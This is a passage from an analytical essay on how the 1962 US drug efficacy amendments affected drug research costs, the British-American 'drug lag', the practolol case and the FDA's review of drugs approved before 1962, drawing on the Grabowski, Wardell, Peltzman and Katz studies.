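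The comparison still measures the combined effect of all the 1962 reforms, not the efficacy requirement alone. British and American regulators also worked differently. Sir Derrick Dunlop, who had chaired the British committee, said its members were part-time outside experts whose careers did not depend on serving, while FDA officials' careers depended on getting decisions right. Grabowski suggested that such institutional differences might matter even more than the legal requirements.

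### From a sixfold fall to a doubled cost

Yearly drug introductions had also fallen in Britain, and Schmidt had cited declines in Europe as evidence of worldwide depletion. But part of the British decline was American in origin. American firms made between 38 and 47 percent of British prescription-drug sales, according to Grabowski, and *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) found that the number of American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain dropped from 57 in 1960–62 to 24 in 1966–68. To limit the effect of this on the comparison, Grabowski and colleagues counted only drugs discovered and introduced in the same country, and divided that count by the country's research spending five years earlier.

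| Period | New drugs per $1 million, United States | New drugs per $1 million, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

In 1963 dollars, American research spending per new drug rose from about $4.3 million in 1960–61 to $25.6 million in 1966–70, or roughly sixfold. British spending rose from about $2.5 million to $6.9 million, or nearly threefold. If American costs had risen only as fast as British costs, a new drug would have cost about $12 million in 1966–70. The actual figure was 2.1 times that. (These amounts include research on combinations and new dosage forms, so they overstate what an NCE cost, but this should not affect the comparison much if the mix of research stayed similar.)

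The regression follows the same logic with yearly data. British productivity fell by about 15 percent a year from 1960 to 1970. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that, without the amendments, American productivity would also have fallen at this rate after 1960. They then used American data for 1954 to 1974 to estimate how much further it fell. The extra drop was equivalent to multiplying the cost of a new drug by 2.3.

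The researchers deliberately chose a procedure that attributes less of the decline to regulation. When they estimated the trend from the American data instead, productivity fell by only about 9 percent a year, which would leave a larger drop for the amendments to explain.

They also tried replacing the sudden change in 1962 with the average time the FDA took to approve an NCE, which rose from seven months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. And because development was getting slower, they let the assumed delay between spending and introduction grow from two and a half years to eight. The results, with a trend that flattens over time, were:

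| Measure of regulation | Delay between research and introduction | Cost per drug multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in 1962 | Five years | 2.36 |
| FDA approval time | Five years | 1.86 |
| Sudden change in 1962 | Rising to eight years | 2.16 |
| FDA approval time | Rising to eight years | 1.83 |

Grabowski and colleagues summarised these estimates as a range of 1.8 to 2.3, but concluded that the amendments had "probably, at a minimum, doubled" the cost. Two of the four estimates in their table are below two, so the table does not support doubling as a minimum, though "about double" is a fair description.

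This is a large effect, but smaller than the one Peltzman found. If companies had spent the same amount on research without the amendments, they would have introduced 1.8 to 2.3 times as many drugs, or about 29 to 37 a year instead of the actual 16. Peltzman forecast 41. The number without the amendments could be higher or lower than this, because higher costs per drug also affect how much companies spend on research, and the British comparison does not estimate that effect.

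### Which way the errors run

Grabowski and colleagues acknowledged two biases that make their estimate too low. Britain also tightened its rules in 1963, so regulation may have caused part of the British decline. And British companies wanted to sell in the United States, so the American rules would have raised their costs too. Grabowski and colleagues attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation, and so subtracted some effects of regulation from their American estimate. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, agree that the second bias probably makes the estimate too low.

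The researchers tested whether British productivity dropped when safety review began in 1963. They estimated a drop of about 30 percent, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that productivity held steady, because with only eleven annual observations, three of them from before the change, even a drop of that size could be due to chance.

The estimate could also be too high, because the British comparison does not control for the disappearance of worthless drugs. British companies could still sell a drug without proving that it worked. If the American law removed ineffective drugs, that alone would have raised research spending per remaining drug. On Peltzman's harsh reading of the medical association's ratings, 20 percent of new drugs in 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. If the law had eliminated only these drugs, measured cost per drug would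 have risen by 25 percent without the loss of any useful drug. Removing this effect would lower the estimated range from 1.8–2.3 to about 1.4–1.8. This allowance is generous, since some doubtful drugs still got through after 1962, but it still leaves a real loss.

The productivity figures also leave out American discoveries sold only abroad. Of the 21 American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain in 1969–71, five had not reached the United States when Grabowski and Vernon compiled their figures. Some of the apparent fall in research productivity therefore reflects drugs that American laboratories invented but American patients could not get, at least for a time.

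The result also depends on the choice of dates. The British figures begin in 1960, so only 1960 and 1961 represent normal productivity before the law. The equation also treats all of 1962 as a year under the new rules, although Congress did not pass them until October and introductions had already slumped. Extending the comparison to 1970–74 almost eliminates the difference between the countries, because productivity had by then fallen eightfold since 1960–61 in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain.

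Grabowski and colleagues suggested that Britain's 1971 requirements caused the late drop in its research productivity. If so, Britain repeated the American experience nine years later, which would be good evidence that rules of this kind reduce productivity. But Britain may have entered a worldwide slump later than America, in which case comparing the two countries in 1966–70 exaggerated the effect of the American law. A few years of British data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly as American companies were moving more of their research to Britain at the time.

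### Small firms and large firms

An industry-wide average can hide very different effects on individual companies. A clinical trial costs much the same whether a large or a small company runs it, so a new testing requirement is harder on a firm with few products to spread the cost over. Large international companies could also test and sell a drug abroad while waiting for the FDA. Grabowski and Vernon found that innovation became concentrated in fewer companies after 1962:

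| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies introducing at least one NCE | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of sales from new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Some of the fall in the number of companies simply reflects the fall in the number of drugs from 233 to 76. It is more telling that the largest four companies' share of sales from new drugs doubled while their share of the whole market barely changed. However, the doubling happened in 1967–71, not immediately after the law, and a few very successful drugs could have greatly affected the figures.

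Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the British comparison again to estimate how FDA regulation affected companies with research budgets of different sizes. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity", while the declines at the largest were moderate. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because the extra sales from reduced competition were worth more than the lost productivity.

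If Thomas is right, regulation mainly harmed small companies and the patients who would have used their drugs, so the profits of the biggest companies would be a poor guide to whether the rules were harmful. Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues take a more favourable view of those leading companies, arguing in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology* that strict approval criteria, together with public research funding and strong patents, helped build an American industry that was good at turning science into effective treatments. They call this only a plausible case, because so many policies contributed. Both accounts could be right, since the rules could have strengthened the survivors while reducing the number of companies that might develop new drugs.

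### A decline that lasted for decades

American research productivity kept falling after companies had adapted to the amendments. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The Independent Institute's *The Decline in R&D Efficiency in the Drug Industry* summarises this as a total decline of around 80-fold.

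An 80-fold decline is a little more than six halvings, and doubling the cost of a drug accounts for one of them. So even if Grabowski and colleagues were right about the 1962 amendments, the law would have reduced productivity about as much as eight to eleven years of the long-run trend. Cohen and colleagues' figures, like Peltzman's, also show costs rising before the law, with research cost per new drug growing by 20 percent a year from 1951 to 1962.

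This is strong evidence against blaming the whole decline on one law, as Peltzman did for the drop in new drugs after 1962, but it is not evidence that the law had no effect. At Scannell's average rate of decline, productivity would have fallen by a little under half between 1960–61 and 1966–70. On Grabowski and colleagues' measure, it fell by five-sixths in the United States and by nearly two-thirds in Britain. The two measures count drugs and spending differently, but the fall in the 1960s looks unusually steep in both countries, and steeper in the United States, which had the stricter rules.

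Drug development costs kept rising without another law on the scale of the 1962 law. Danzon and Keuffel cite estimates that the cost of an approved drug, including failures and the cost of tying up capital, grew from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s and about $1.2 to $1.3 billion in the 2000s. They found no major change in explicit regulatory requirements that would account for the increase.

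The requirements may still have grown in practice. The average number of people in the trials supporting an application rose from 1,576 in 1977–80 to 5,303 in the late 1990s. In the 1990s, spending on clinical trials grew by 11.8 percent a year, compared with 2.3 percent for the laboratory and animal work before them. But companies had other reasons to run bigger trials. More of their drugs were for chronic diseases, which require longer studies, and insurers increasingly wanted evidence that a drug was worth its price. Danzon and Keuffel could not determine how much of the increase was due to regulation.

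More recent research has examined smaller regulatory differences within the United States. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues found that when FDA review takes three months longer for a category of drugs, companies have on average one fewer drug in development in that category. This supports the idea that delay discourages research, and fits the estimates based on approval times. It does not measure the effect of the efficacy requirement, which mostly adds work before FDA review begins.

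Research productivity can also fall because demand grows. When grain prices rise, farmers start to cultivate poorer land and the average yield per acre falls, even though nobody has become worse at farming. In *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D*, Myers and Pauly (2019) apply this reasoning, originally David Ricardo's, to drug companies over the previous three decades. They found that growing demand explains much of the growth in research spending, as companies pursued projects that would not have been worthwhile in a smaller market, but that the productivity of research itself had also declined significantly. This also complicates the British comparison for the 1960s, because if demand for drugs grew faster in the United States than in Britain, American productivity would have fallen faster even under identical rules.

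Profits followed a different course from productivity. The economist David Schwartzman estimated that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced in 1966–72, low enough that one might have expected companies to cut research. Yet *A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D* found that the average drug of the 1970s earned roughly the industry's 9 percent cost of capital, and that drugs from the second half of the decade did markedly better than those from the first. That study took into account the higher drug prices of the 1980s, which helped companies keep paying for research even as each new drug cost more to develop.

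## Medicines that reached Britain years before the United States

Senator Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was the person best placed to answer. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) reported that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell could name drugs that made up this gap, which critics of the FDA were already calling the drug lag.

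### Counting 180 drugs

Wardell took nine areas of medicine and listed the new drugs that went on sale in either country between 1962 and 1971. If a drug had reached both countries by the end of 1971, he compared the dates. If it had reached only one, he counted how long patients there had had it to themselves. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a 1975 book written with a Rochester colleague, give the totals:

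| Where the drug was on sale by the end of 1971 | Drugs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, from the same year | 14 | None |
| Both, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| Both, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years so far |
| United States only | 21 | 3.2 years so far |

Among the 82 drugs available in both countries, those that reached Britain first did so by a combined 120 years, and those that reached the United States first by a combined 59. Averaged over all 82, Britain's net lead was only about nine months per drug. Most of the gap therefore came from drugs that were still available in only one of the two countries.

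Some of the 77 drugs that only Britain had in 1971 later reached the United States. One was cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks. It went on sale in Britain in 1968 and in the United States in 1973, five and a half years later. The table therefore counts some late drugs as missing. It also understates the typical delay, because it leaves out delays that had not yet ended.

The gap was widest for heart, respiratory, digestive and antibacterial drugs and for diuretics, which make the body shed water. For cancer, each country had about as many exclusive drugs as the other. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, gives Britain's lead by type of medicine:

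| Type of medicine | British lead, 1977–87 |
|---|---|
| Respiratory | 5.1 years |
| Cardiovascular | 3.2 years |
| Central nervous system | 3.2 years |
| Cancer | 2.9 years |
| Anaesthetic and painkilling | 2.0 years |
| Gastrointestinal | 2.0 years |
| Hormonal | 1.4 years |
| Anti-infective | 0.8 years |

Wardell also reported where the United States ranked among countries to get a drug. It was the 51st to get rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 106th to get the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. These rankings can exaggerate the delays. By Wardell and Lasagna's count, the United States was the 50th country to approve lithium for manic depression, but only a year after Britain.

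### Whether the extra drugs were worth having

To find out whether Britain's additional drugs benefited patients, Wardell reviewed the published trials and side effects of individual drugs and then surveyed doctors. Specialists at British teaching hospitals estimated what would happen to their patients without the newer drugs. They thought only a third of asthma patients would be unaffected by losing salbutamol and a similar drug, orciprenaline. For stomach ulcers, they thought a fifth of the patients who took carbenoxolone were avoiding an operation because of it.

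In Rochester, Wardell gave doctors a list of twelve drugs. The average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them, and doctors who knew about a drug generally wanted it. Only six of 45 relevant specialists had heard of salbutamol, which British specialists were using more than any other asthma drug of its kind.

These surveys show that British experts used the drugs and that most Americans were unfamiliar with them. They are much weaker evidence of how much the drugs helped patients, because the British doctors were judging treatments they had chosen. Wardell and Lasagna warned that the answers were subjective, and their review of carbenoxolone found no clear proof that it reduced the eventual need for surgery.

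Some of the extra drugs hardly mattered. The FDA had cited guanoxan, a blood pressure drug that could damage the liver, as a danger Americans had avoided. Wardell and Lasagna replied that British doctors reserved it for patients whom nothing else helped, and estimated that patients spent less than 0.25 percent as many days on it as on the leading alternative. This is a good reply to the FDA's point about harm, but it also means that Americans lost very little by not having guanoxan.

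They also looked for drugs that only Britain had and later withdrew or restricted because of side effects. They found three, and thought these had done little damage. In one American hospital study they cite, only two of 27 drug-caused deaths involved new or recent drugs. But few patients take new drugs, so the number of deaths per patient treated would be a better test. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained.

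Britain approved a benzodiazepine for sleep, much safer in overdose than the older barbiturates, five years before the United States did. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans in those years, and that a third of these deaths, about 1,200, were preventable, judging by how far New Zealand's doctors had switched to the safer drug. However, American pharmacies already stocked Valium, another benzodiazepine, which the FDA had not approved for sleep. Doctors could still prescribe it for sleep, but the lack of approval discouraged them. If the estimate is right, many of the preventable deaths were due to Valium's restrictive label rather than the lack of a safer drug.

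### Four years without a new heart drug

The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them. The official distrusted whatever drug companies said and believed there were generally enough drugs already. One account called both attitudes sound but said he carried them to extremes.

In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin, which almost everyone had at home, prevented second heart attacks. According to Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), another FDA reviewer asked for more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, and Squibb gave up. Five years later the government's own National Institutes of Health began a $16 million study of the same question.

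FDA managers started to clear the bottlenecks in drug review in 1970, and in 1972 they moved two heart specialists to other work. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader protested that the agency was giving in to industry. An official inquiry reported in 1977 that managers had purged reviewers who were adversarial towards companies, and had sometimes broken the law in doing so. It also found that the managers had acted because they themselves favoured easier approvals, not because the industry controlled them.

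The FDA's public position also changed. In 1973 Henry Simmons, then head of its drugs bureau, told Nelson's subcommittee that he knew of no significant foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked a good alternative. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the FDA would accept a drug as safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough to approve it.

By September 1974 Richard Crout had taken over the bureau. Testifying alongside Wardell before Senator Edward Kennedy, he said that the FDA "would modify that statement today", because some of the missing drugs offered modest gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. He called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result" of the legal standards, but opposed repealing the 1962 amendments. Wardell testified that the FDA had improved markedly in the previous two and a half years. Congress had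 not changed the law in that time, so at least part of the lag had not been an inevitable result of it.

### Practolol and the other beta-blockers

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. The first important one, propranolol, reached Britain in 1965 and the United States in 1968. The FDA initially approved it only for certain heart rhythm disturbances and a few uncommon conditions. In 1973 it approved propranolol for angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. In 1975 it had still not approved the drug for high blood pressure, although some American textbooks already described that use. Doctors could prescribe propranolol for unapproved purposes, but they lacked the manufacturer's instructions for those uses and faced greater risk in a malpractice suit.

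Practolol, which the British company ICI sold as Eraldin, affected the airways less than propranolol did, so it suited some patients with asthma who could not take propranolol. It was one of the two heart drugs Peltzman had named at the hearings. In the United States, large trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol had stopped for a time because these drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse.

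The danger from practolol turned out instead to be damage to the skin, eyes and lining of the abdomen. Britain's drug safety committee learned in June 1974 that the drug might cause skin and eye disorders, according to ministers' answers in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. ICI wrote to doctors that July and again in October, according to a debate in Hansard (1976). In December a letter in *The Lancet* described sclerosing peritonitis, in which the lining of the abdomen thickens and scars. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, reported on 27 patients with dry, scarred eyes, three of whom had lost much of their sight. ICI's tablets left the market in 1976.

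By July 1976 the committee knew of 14 patients who had died after taking practolol, 12 of them with damage to the gut, a minister reported in Hansard. By November 1978 it had received 2,185 reports of suspected reactions, with about 1,130 mentions of eye damage and 309 of deafness (Hansard, 1978). Another minister explained that some of the illnesses were coincidental and that doctors had probably missed other cases (Hansard, 1981).

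Wardell defended practolol even after this. In a 1979 article, he estimated that it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. One trial had found fewer deaths among heart attack survivors who took practolol, though nearly all the benefit was in patients whose attack had damaged the front of the heart. Later in the article, he used the same figure for alprenolol, a different beta-blocker, which Sweden had approved for this purpose three years earlier. Over those three years, that would mean 30,000 deaths from the American delay. He gave no calculation for the 10,000 in the article, so it is best treated as a well-informed critic's guess.

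Even so, beta-blockers would probably have saved far more American lives than practolol took. The United States had about four times Britain's population, so the same death rate from practolol would have meant about 56 recorded American deaths. If the true number were ten times higher, it would be 560 over several years. Beta-blockers would still have saved 1,000 lives a year even if Wardell's estimate were ten times too high. Practolol's harms also included blindness and deafness, but counting them probably would not reverse the result.

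This argument supports giving beta-blockers to heart attack patients, but it does little to support using practolol in particular. If other beta-blockers prevented deaths equally well, patients could have had the benefit without the side effects peculiar to practolol. Propranolol, another beta-blocker, was on sale in the United States throughout the 1970s, but heart attack patients there mostly lacked good evidence that such drugs would help them and official approval for that use.

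With hindsight, Britain made a type I error by approving practolol for patients who could have taken a similar drug, and the United States made a type II error by restricting beta-blockers as a group. American caution protected Americans from practolol's injuries, but nobody had foreseen them. Requiring proof of efficacy would not have kept practolol off the market, because it worked.

Larger trials might have helped, but only up to a point. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that a trial needs 300 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, and about 3,000 for one that affects one in a thousand. They therefore wanted earlier approval combined with close monitoring afterwards, and praised Britain's monitoring as much better than America's. Practolol is a difficult case for that argument, because a minister told Parliament that most of the suspected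 reactions had occurred before or during 1974, the year the committee first recognised the connection (Hansard, 1978). In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) call practolol the first British drug disaster after thalidomide and argue that British controls were less forceful than the public believed.

### Late drugs and lost benefits

A drug can also reach a country later because the company applied there later. Salbutamol, cromolyn and practolol were all British products, and it would be natural for a British firm to start at home. But that doesn't explain why the United States was the 15th country to get the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the 39th to get the antibiotic cephalexin, since Wardell lists both as developed by American firms.

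American companies were increasingly starting human trials abroad. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues (1978), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that in 1973 these companies began human testing of 34 percent of their new compounds outside the United States, and that the four largest did so for half of theirs. This was partly a business decision, but FDA practice also gave them reasons for it. Wardell quotes a 1977 FDA proposal on beta-blockers that would have required a company with adequate foreign trials to run two more in the United States, although the statute did not require trials to be done there.

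The average lag also treats every drug as equally valuable. In *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner* (1994), Dranove and Meltzer studied the time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to its FDA approval. That time had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since 1962. They found that companies and regulators moved important drugs through faster than less important ones, and concluded that earlier work had probably overstated the harm from delay.

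The average delay across drugs can overstate the loss to patients if the most important drugs arrive sooner. If nine minor drugs each arrive four years late and one major drug arrives one year late, the average delay is 3.7 years. But if the major drug does as much good as the other nine together, the average weighted by benefit is only 2.5 years. L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is an example of an important drug that was approved faster. The FDA approved it in 1970 before the usual phase 3 trials, and Wardell reports that congressmen with the disease had pressed for this.

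Dranove and Meltzer's finding is a reason to lower estimates of the losses that are based on the average lag, but not to dismiss the losses. A major drug can reach patients sooner than a minor one and still arrive later than it would have under easier rules. Cromolyn and propranolol were important enough that specialists wanted them, but American patients waited years for cromolyn and for major uses of propranolol.

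### How the lag reversed

The gap began to narrow in the 1970s, though not on every measure. Among new drugs that appeared in 1972–76 and had reached only one of the two countries, Britain had 2.6 times as many as the United States, down from nearly four times as many in the previous decade. But among drugs that reached both, the ratio of those introduced first in Britain to those introduced first in the United States rose from 1.7 to 2.4. Lasagna and colleagues attributed the narrowing to several causes, including better American trials, more realistic FDA practices, greater caution in Britain and foreign firms' success in entering the American market, but could not say how much each contributed.

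In 1977–87 the numbers of exclusive drugs were much closer, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. However, while 41 drugs reached the United States first, 114 still reached Britain first, by an average of just over five years. That lead was no shorter in the second half of the period than in the first.

By the late 1990s, more new drugs were available in the United States than in Britain. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2003) followed 85 new compounds that companies launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998. The United States got 73 of them, or 86 percent, more than any of the other 24 markets in the study. In Wardell's 1962–71 sample, the United States had 57 percent of the drugs and Britain had 88 percent. The samples differ in the kinds of drugs and length of follow-up, and these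 figures compare availability, not approval dates, but the change is too large to dismiss.

The efficacy requirement was in force throughout, so its existence alone cannot explain why American patients had fewer new drugs than British patients in the 1960s but more than patients in other countries in the 1990s. One likely reason for the change is faster review, which companies helped pay for through user fees from 1992. Another is high American prices, which made the United States an attractive place to launch early. Danzon and colleagues argue that a company may delay or skip a launch in a country where the price is low, because that price can reduce what it earns elsewhere. Drugs also often arrive late in countries that did not set the rules they first had to meet. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman note that the cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt twelve years after its American approval.

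Proving efficacy may still have delayed medicines after the reversal, because the lag measures only the difference between the two countries, and Britain had required formal proof since 1971. If patients in both countries waited three years for the same trials, the lag would be zero.

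## The review of drugs approved before 1962

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. Since 1938 the FDA had approved thousands of drugs on evidence of safety alone, and now had to decide which of them worked. About three in ten failed, a much higher rate than Peltzman had found among new drugs. The failure rate is also relevant to the argument, which he had raised in a footnote and rejected, that proof of efficacy can help innovation by giving doctors a reason to trust new medicines.

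### Sixty years of rulings

In April 1966 the FDA, under its new commissioner James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate drugs approved before 1962, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013). The Academy's panels of specialists relied on published studies, material from the manufacturers and their own clinical experience, and ran no new trials. They considered more than 3,400 drugs and over 16,000 claims about what those drugs could do.

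The FDA reviewed the panels' reports and issued its own rulings. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a company could keep selling a drug for any use supported by substantial evidence. If the evidence was lacking, the company could ask for a hearing, and if it lost, the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug. Each ruling also covered identical and closely related products, which companies had put on the market without separate approval. These products outnumbered the approved drugs.

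By 1984, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective (65 percent) and 1,051 not effective (31 percent), with 167 still pending. The panels could classify a drug as needing further study, but a final ruling had to be either effective or not effective. Companies could no longer sell the products found not effective or copies of them, so probably more than 1,051 products had to leave the market.

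The review still isn't finished. On 27 May 2026 the FDA issued its final decision on certain pills that combine oestrogen with male hormones, in a case whose original number dates from 1976. Five cases remain open, including one on amphetamines and one on slow-release nitroglycerin, a heart medicine. The FDA lets companies keep selling a drug until its case closes, so a company defending a doubtful old drug gains sales from every month of delay and has good reason to ask for a hearing. Delay usually has the opposite effect, because a company loses sales while it waits for the FDA to approve a new drug.

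The review also helped to create the generic drug industry. Once the FDA had ruled that an old drug worked, it made little sense to demand new trials from every company that wanted to copy it after the patent expired. In 1969 the agency therefore let these companies file a shorter application without running their own trials (Hemphill and Sampat 2025, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*). Only drugs approved before 1962 qualified until Congress extended the option to newer ones in 1984. Before then, more than 100 of the newer drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even though their patents had expired.

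### Why so many more drugs failed than Peltzman found

Peltzman, interpreting the American Medical Association's ratings harshly, counted 8 of the 80 new chemical entities (NCEs) from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven. The failure rate in the FDA's review was three times as high.

Most of the difference probably arises because Peltzman looked only at NCEs, while the Academy also reviewed combinations and other reworkings of existing drugs. By Peltzman's count, companies introduced about seven of these reworkings for every NCE from 1951 to 1962, and about 80 percent of the reworkings were combinations. If the reviewed drugs had the same mix, and 10 percent of the NCEs among them failed, then about a third of the reworkings must have failed to bring the total to 31 percent.

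The FDA also used a different standard of proof. It wanted controlled studies, which were uncommon when companies launched many of these drugs. A useful old drug could fail because nobody had thought it worth a trial, so the 31 percent doesn't measure how many drugs were worthless. But a drug with one proven use and four unproven ones counted as effective, so the share of false or unsupported claims may well have been higher. Peltzman's 10 percent covers only the 80 of 111 NCEs from those years that the medical association had evaluated. The other 31 may have included drugs that doctors had already given up on.

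Finally, the FDA's figures give a rarely used cough syrup the same weight as a bestseller, while Peltzman measured waste in money. But his estimate left out combinations and other reworked products, which sold about as much as the new chemical entities.

A rough calculation suggests that this omission matters. Peltzman's figures imply that the NCEs launched in a typical year had sales of roughly $150 million a year, scaled to the 1970 market. If the other new products sold as much, and a third of that spending went on ineffective ones, the waste would be $50 million a year. If sales of the ineffective products fell by about 15 percent a year, as sales of Peltzman's doubtful NCEs did, the total waste on each year's launches would be $200 million at his discount rate of 10 percent. That is half the net loss of about $400 million that he attributed to the law. If their sales held steady, the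 total would be $500 million, more than the whole loss.

His data give some support to the higher figure. These other products' average market share had risen from 6.4 to 7.7 percent four years after introduction, though that average includes the ones that worked. But the calculation also overstates the law's benefit, because patients wasted only part of the price when one ingredient of a combination helped, and because the law did not prevent all of the waste. The review doesn't prove that the amendments were worth their cost, but it makes Peltzman's view that ineffective drugs were a trivial problem very hard to defend.

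### Drugs as a market for lemons

If doctors kept buying products that failed the review, they presumably could not tell which drugs worked. That can harm the makers of good drugs as well as patients. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $20 a prescription and half are worthless, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most $10. If a good drug costs $14 a prescription to develop and make, its maker will drop it, while the maker of a worthless drug that costs $1 stays in business.

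In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how sellers of good second-hand cars struggle to convince buyers that their cars aren't "lemons". Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, applies this problem to medicines. Senator Kefauver had argued that drug companies profited from doctors' ignorance and had to be forced to tell the truth. Katz instead considers an honest company that wants to prove its drug works but has no way to convince anyone. If FDA approval solves that problem, it helps the company as well as burdening it.

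Medicines are especially prone to this because neither patients nor doctors learn much from experience. A patient can tell whether a painkiller works, but not whether a drug has prevented a heart attack. Guarantees don't help much. In 1891 the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes, offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it as directed. A Mrs Carlill caught influenza, sued, and won. The makers then doubled the reward, made it harder to claim, and advertised the ball as a cure for eighteen more ailments.

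Katz also objects to how economists count the costs of regulation. Companies would have to spend money persuading doctors even without the FDA, so the true cost of the rule is only what it adds to that spending. Some companies already run more trials than the FDA requires, hoping to outsell a rival. And because a drug that plainly works costs less to get approved than a marginal one, the rule should discourage bad drugs more than good ones.

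Peltzman answered that if approval had raised the value of new drugs by more than it cost, companies would have introduced more of them after 1962, but they introduced far fewer. Katz replies that annual approvals rose by 35 percent in the 1980s and by another 48 percent in the 1990s. The increase is weak support for Katz's argument because biology was advancing quickly in those decades.

Prices and sales offer a more direct test of whether the amendments made doctors trust new drugs more. If they did, each new drug should have sold better or at a higher price. In Peltzman's data, the average new chemical entity's share of prescriptions hardly changed, and its price premium over older drugs fell from 26 to 17 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The data show no sign of a large gain in trust, though the thalidomide disaster may have destroyed as much trust as the new law created.

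The theory also has trouble explaining the 1950s. A market for lemons should discourage serious research, but companies were then introducing about 40 NCEs a year, including many of the century's most important drugs, without having to prove efficacy. The theory describes the age of the smoke ball better than the years just before 1962, when buyers could already rely on the FDA's safety review and the reputations of large companies. It also fits the combination drugs better than the NCEs.

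Economic theory doesn't settle whether approval rules help innovation on balance. In the model from *Asymmetric information in the access to pharmaceutical markets*, the answer depends on how well trials identify poor drugs, how likely buyers are to recognize those drugs on their own, costs, and preferences. By that reasoning, requiring proof of efficacy should do more good for a drug that prevents strokes than for one that relieves headaches.

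### How a veto produces evidence

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which the power of a regulator such as the FDA to refuse approval makes a company run trials that it would otherwise skip. Neither the company nor the regulator knows the drug's exact quality, x, though the company knows a little more. The company can pay for up to two trials before it applies, and it earns x if the drug goes on sale. The regulator values an approval at x − k, so it approves only drugs whose expected quality is above k.

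A simplified version, with one trial and no private information, shows why this matters. Suppose the existing evidence on a drug is equivalent to ten patients, three of whom it helped. Its expected success rate is 30 percent. The trial adds one more patient:

- If the drug helps that patient, the estimate rises to 4 out of 11, or 36 percent. The chance of this is 30 percent.
- If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 3 out of 11, or 27 percent. The chance of this is 70 percent.

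On average, the estimate stays at 30 percent. Without a regulator, the company can sell the drug whatever the result, so it sells the drug untested, because a trial would cost money without raising its expected earnings. If the regulator requires an estimate of at least 32 percent, the company can't sell the untested drug, and it will run the trial for the 30 percent chance of approval if the trial is cheap enough.

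Suppose ten companies each have a drug like this, and doctors already have an old one that helps 32 percent of patients. Without trials, doctors should keep using the old drug, because the new ones help only 30 percent on average. If the companies run trials, about three of the ten drugs pass, and doctors can switch to those, which have an expected success rate of 36 percent. The trials don't improve any of the drugs, but doctors use more new ones because they know which to choose.

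In the full model, too, the trials reduce buyers' uncertainty about the drugs on sale, so buyers become more likely to try a new drug and to switch to a better one, even if they don't mind risk. A cost-benefit study that measures only whether the regulator blocked bad drugs would leave out this effect. The regulator still makes both type I and type II errors, because it can't always distinguish companies with weaker drugs from those with stronger ones.

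The example also shows a gap in the model. If doctors refuse to prescribe untested drugs, companies have their own reason to run trials, and the veto adds much less. This cannot happen in the model, because approval and purchase are separate stages and a company's earnings depend on the drug's actual quality, whether or not anyone has demonstrated it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is a simplification and that they have not counted all the costs of approval. Whether the veto is needed therefore depends on whether buyers will accept a product without good evidence. American doctors often did before 1962, as the 1,051 failures show.

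### Certification without a veto

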